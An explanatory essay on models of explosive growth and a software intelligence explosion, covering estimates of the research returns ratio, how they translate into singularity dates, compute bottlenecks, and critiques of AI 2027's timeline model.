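The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises Solow's knife-edge objection to forecasts of explosive growth. Suppose land and minerals are scarce enough to make output proportional to A·K^0.95, where A is technology and K is capital. If more capital improves technology so that A rises as K^0.1, output rises as K^1.05 and reaches infinity in finite time. If A rises only as K^0.03, the total exponent is 0.98 and growth gradually slows.

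Nobody knows whether the exponent would be above or below 1, and growth need not change much at first if it rises above 1. With an exponent of 1.05, an economy growing at 3% a year would be 667 years from its singularity.

### Tasks that people still have to do

These equations assume complete automation. In practice, machines take over some tasks before others, and the remaining tasks can limit total output. Suppose that making a product takes ten hours of work, and that machines come to do nine of those hours instantly. Each product still needs one hour of a person's time, so the same workers can make at most ten times as many products.

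The pace of growth then depends on how quickly the remaining human share shrinks. Let machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, and let people move to whatever is left. If every task is essential, output after t years is

1/(1 − 0.01t)

times its starting level, which is a hyperbola. Automation proceeds at the same pace throughout, yet the growth rate it produces is 1% a year at the start, 2% after 50 years, 5% after 80 and 10% after 90. The model reaches infinity in year 100, when the last task goes. If the final 5% of tasks resist automation, growth from this source climbs to 20% a year and then stops, with output at 20 times its starting level.

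The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links, and find that they keep the acceleration from automation slow even when machines do most of the work. Growth accelerates faster if people can do without the tasks that remain. The example assumes that customers never accept a product that skips the human hour, so it probably overstates the delay for many goods. It may be about right for research that needs clinical trials or years of observation.

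### Ord's four phases

The two-sector economy and the shrinking share of human work both begin with growth that looks ordinary. Ord expects AI research to begin the same way. The two limits he describes, on the length of a round and on the room for improvement, divide an intelligence explosion into four phases: a slow exponential at the pace of human research, acceleration, a fast exponential, and levelling off.

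The growth rate follows an S-curve through the first three phases, as it does in the two-sector economy, where it rises from 2% to 30%. Ord points out that this rise slows before the acceleration phase ends, so a hyperbola would fit only the earlier part of that phase. In the two-sector example, the growth rate more than doubles between years 15 and 20 and doubles again by year 25. It never exceeds 30%, but a forecaster who extended the pattern from those years would expect a singularity within a few years.

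An observer in the slow phase can't tell from total growth alone how high the growth rate will later be. In the two-sector economy, a new sector growing at 15% would bring total growth to 2.5% in about year 27 instead of year 10, and total growth could then only approach 15%. Because total growth is 2.5% in both cases, the observer has to look at the new sector to tell them apart.

### What would count as an early sign

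In late 2026 the world economy is growing by roughly 3% a year, and output per hour in American businesses by roughly 2%. Neither figure is unusual. The world economy doubled in size between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of about 3.7% a year.

Ordinary growth today is strong evidence against a single hyperbola running from antiquity to an explosion in the 2040s, because growth on that path would already be far higher. It is weak evidence against an explosion that starts with automation, because total growth in the two-sector economy is still 2.5% ten years before it reaches 8%.

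Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the world economy. Several years of growth faster than any on record would be a clear sign that it was starting, even at rates well below 30%, and especially if the rate kept rising. Output per hour in the richest countries is the best measure to watch, because poorer countries can grow very fast by adopting existing technology, as Japan once did, and then slow down as they catch up. A single year of fast growth means little in any country, since recovery from a recession can also produce one.

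Figures for whole economies give a late warning, however. Hanson suggests looking for processes that are still small but already grow at the pace of the next mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. One of his models gives the same doubling time, 15 years, for the industrial economy. Journals would therefore have been a good guide in 1750 to the growth of the twentieth century. But picking them out is easy only in hindsight, and Hanson notes that fast-growing processes almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the economy around them.

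A fast-growing AI industry is therefore a sign that explosive growth is starting only if it keeps its pace as it becomes a larger part of the economy. Whether it can depends on how much of its growth still requires people. The need for more workers has held growth back, and it still will if AI companies have to double their staff to double their output. That limit would be gone if they could double output without hiring more researchers, builders and chip engineers.

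Investment can also look like the start of explosive growth. Building data centres adds to output during construction, whether or not the computers later make anyone more productive. For the feedback to work, the computers must raise output enough to pay for more of them, and output per hour should keep rising faster after construction slows.

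## Judging dates derived from AI improving AI

If AI companies could double their research without hiring anyone, the feedback that weakened in the wider economy around 1960 could return inside a single industry. Several recent forecasts try to predict when this would happen by fitting an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge to the record of AI research. They then calculate how soon progress would run away once AI systems had replaced the researchers. The calculation is short, but it depends on a ratio that nobody has measured well.

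### The research-feedback model

Let A be the quality of AI software, for example the amount of useful work it gets from each unit of computing power. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the equation

A' = A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Li and colleagues based their version, which includes a deployment delay, on this equation. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of A divides that rate by 2^β if effort stays the same.

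With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

A' = c·A^(1−β)·A^λ = c·A^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant. This is the power-law equation x' = kx^p with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is larger than β, which is why the returns ratio r = λ/β has to be above 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero even though AI does all the work, because each improvement adds too few researchers to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one.

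Papers define r differently, which matters when comparing them. Ord uses r for the growth exponent itself. With the usual estimates, the two definitions happen to give almost the same value, about 1.39.

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet observed an AI industry without human researchers, so the estimates come from years in which people did the work. Suppose that during those years quality grew at a constant rate g_A and effort at a constant rate g_E. The growth rate of quality is A^(−β)·E^λ, which stays constant only if the two factors offset each other, so that β·g_A = λ·g_E. Therefore

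r = λ/β = g_A/g_E.

The ratio counts how many times quality doubled for each doubling of effort.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three branches of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill approximated effort by the number of published papers, and measured quality using earlier estimates of how fast algorithms had become more efficient. Their central values for r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the three branches' results and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.

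The 90% interval often given with this figure, 0.727 to 2.094, applies only to computer vision. The interval for reinforcement learning is wider, from 0.380 to 2.708. The interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.069 to 3.212.

Tadepalli (2026) lists these estimates alongside others in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared the doubling times of software in several fields with the growth of research inputs and estimated a range of 1 to 4. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess and estimated a central value below 1.

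| Field and source | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields, Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |

Most of these central values are above 1, but the measurements behind them are poor. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design feature that language models took from computer vision. If research outside the counted field grew more slowly than research inside it, the true r is higher than the estimate. Computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years, biases the estimate in the other direction. Some algorithms help only on very large computers, so part of the progress credited to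 research effort may have come from the hardware. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers.

The value λ = 1.40 is also odd. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast.

### From r to a date

The formula for the singularity date is 1 divided by (p − 1) times the starting growth rate. For the growth rate, Chan and colleagues rely on an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. That is a rate of ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 a month, so

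t* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months.

At a constant growth rate, software would be about six times better after a year. Under this equation, it would be 26 times better after a year and infinitely better less than five months after that.

Because growth accelerates from the first day, the first doubling takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5. Li and colleagues point out that if the first doubling does take 4.5 months, the predicted date moves to 19.0 months.

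Chan and colleagues don't expect anything to become infinite on either date. They read the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They conclude that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so a tenfold increase takes about 8.5 doublings. This claim needs a much weaker assumption than an infinity does, because r has to stay at these levels only while software improves about 370-fold.

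The 16.7 months also start only on the day AI takes over all of the research. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. If full automation came as early as that, the calculation would give late 2029. Counting from September 2026, when the paper appeared, would instead give early 2028.

The choice of r matters even more. The table keeps β at 1.01 and shows the time from full automation to the singularity. The last column uses a starting doubling time of nine months, which matches the rate of efficiency progress Tadepalli adopts.

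| r | Start: one doubling per 4.5 months | Start: one doubling per 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | never | never |
| 1.07 | 92 months | 184 months |
| 1.26 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 33 months |
| 1.89 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2.09 | 6 months | 12 months |

Every value in the first column comes from the published estimates or their intervals, yet the predicted singularity can be six months away, fifteen years away, or never happen. Knowing r alone doesn't determine the date either. If λ is 1, which economists would allow, and β is lowered to keep r at 1.39, the predicted time rises from 16.7 months to 23.

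The 17-month figure also depends on starting the calculation from today's pace of progress, which ignores the jump in the workforce that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Taken literally, the model implies that a thousandfold larger workforce would speed up progress by a factor of 1000^1.4, or about 16,000, so the singularity would follow full automation in less than an hour.

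Ho and Whitfill criticise the model for this kind of result. The model was built for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. They argue that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

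### A range of dates instead of one

When improvements arrive at random times, as in the version that Li and colleagues used to study detection, the condition for a singularity stays the same but its date varies. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the singularity comes after 19.0 months on average, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. The calculation treats all the constants as known exactly, so this spread comes only from the random timing of improvements. It would be narrower if progress came in many small steps.

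Not knowing r adds far more uncertainty. Li and colleagues choose a distribution for r that matches the computer-vision interval, and leave out luck. In 74% of cases r is above 1 and there is a singularity. Among those cases, the median time to the singularity is 17.3 months, close to the figure from the single best estimate of r, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten.

The long delays come from values of r just above 1. The time to the singularity is inversely proportional to λ − β, so halving a small difference doubles the wait. For large t, the chance of waiting longer than t months shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, which is so slow that the average wait is infinite, even counting only the cases that end in a singularity. A forecaster using this model can therefore give a median date but not a mean date.

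The median rises from 17.3 months to about 27 months if it includes the 26% of cases in which r is below 1 and no singularity comes. It falls to about seven months if the interval for language models is used instead of the one for computer vision. Li and colleagues say their figures are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

Decisions inside the companies would also move the date. If a company assigned half of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety, from the beginning, the wait in the model would grow by a factor of 2^1.4, from 16.7 months to 44. Assigning a fixed share to other work can only postpone the singularity, but raising that share as the software improves can prevent it. With the central estimates, growth becomes only exponential if the share reaches 47% when the software is ten times better than at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times better.

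### More researchers or better ones

Up to this point A has stood for efficiency, so progress has meant more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. Ord calls this a labour explosion. Tadepalli thinks the difference matters, because the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads a fixed number of computers over more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and the model has a singularity only if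 both ratios are above 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. Based on how long different research tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still had to do. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, well above 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

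Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a roughly even chance of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, which comes from past AI development and is very noisy. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of the draws.

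The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's range for it runs from one doubling every 4 months to one every 20 months. Of the fifth of his draws with the fastest progress, 85% led to an explosion, while none of the slowest fifth did. The 16.7-month date is based on a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is close to the fast end of his range, but that figure is for the efficiency of training models, and Tadepalli is mainly interested in the efficiency of running them.

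### Whether computing power would hold research back

Neither the standard model nor Tadepalli's includes the computers that researchers need for experiments. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers rises sharply, but the stock of computers stays roughly the same.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. From the shares of spending at AI companies, they estimate that computing power contributes about two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. A common formula for combining two inputs, known as Cobb-Douglas, then gives

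E = K^(2/3)·L^(1/3),

where K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the number of researchers. If K is fixed, doubling L raises research effort by only 26%. The ratio that decides whether there is a singularity becomes r/3, so r itself would have to exceed 3. None of their central estimates comes near that.

They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, measuring effort by computing power and staff instead of papers. Computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Weighting computing power by two-thirds and staff by one-third gives growth in effort of about 1.15 a year, so r is roughly 0.96, slightly below the threshold even before the division by three.

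Under a less forgiving formula, research effort has a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the question, considers a version with a constant ρ that measures how well researchers can replace computers. When ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, the formula is

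E = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative, and E approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Such a ceiling rules out a singularity, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort levels off. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe is still possible, at least for a time.

The right formula depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how much discovery depends on computing, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing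 budgets and comparing what they discover. Until someone does, a date that ignores the computing needed for experiments is best read as the earliest possible under the model.

Training runs are another constraint. They can take three months or more, and any fixed delay, however short, keeps growth from becoming literally infinite by a finite date.

### AI 2027 and its shrinking doublings

Other forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizons instead of using the research equation. The best known is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario from 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, also published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In one version of the trend, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

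If the first doubling takes a time d, all the doublings together take

d·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = d/(1 − 0.9) = 10d.

Infinitely many doublings therefore take ten times as long as the first, and the horizon follows a power law with a growth exponent of about 1.15. The table shows how long an AI system with a one-hour horizon would take to reach longer horizons, in multiples of the first doubling time.

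| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| a working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| a working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| a thousand working years | 20.9 | 8.9 |
| infinite | never | 10 |

If the first doubling takes four months, the shrinking doubling time brings a one-year horizon forward from month 44 to month 27. The percentage strongly affects the total time. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the whole series would last 20 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 10 times, and at 20% less it would last only 5 times as long.

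*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, objects to this curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a post on LessWrong, summarises the objection as being that the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years from any starting point. The total time of 10d doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so if the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour.

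In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters conceded some errors. Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, roughly doubling the wait from the scenario's publication in April 2025. The forecasters still disagreed with most of the criticisms and argued, perhaps rightly, that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

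The group has since published a new model. Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is a different milestone from the superhuman coder, so the dates for the two can't be compared directly.

### What AI companies report about the loop

AI companies report that AI is doing more of their work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent running time for every human workday.

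None of these figures gives r, because they don't measure how much the agents' work improves the next system. Li and colleagues add that OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period and that people still had to steer the research. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. To improve estimates of r, they want companies to disclose how much of their research spending goes to people, to computing power for experiments and to computing power for running AI researchers.
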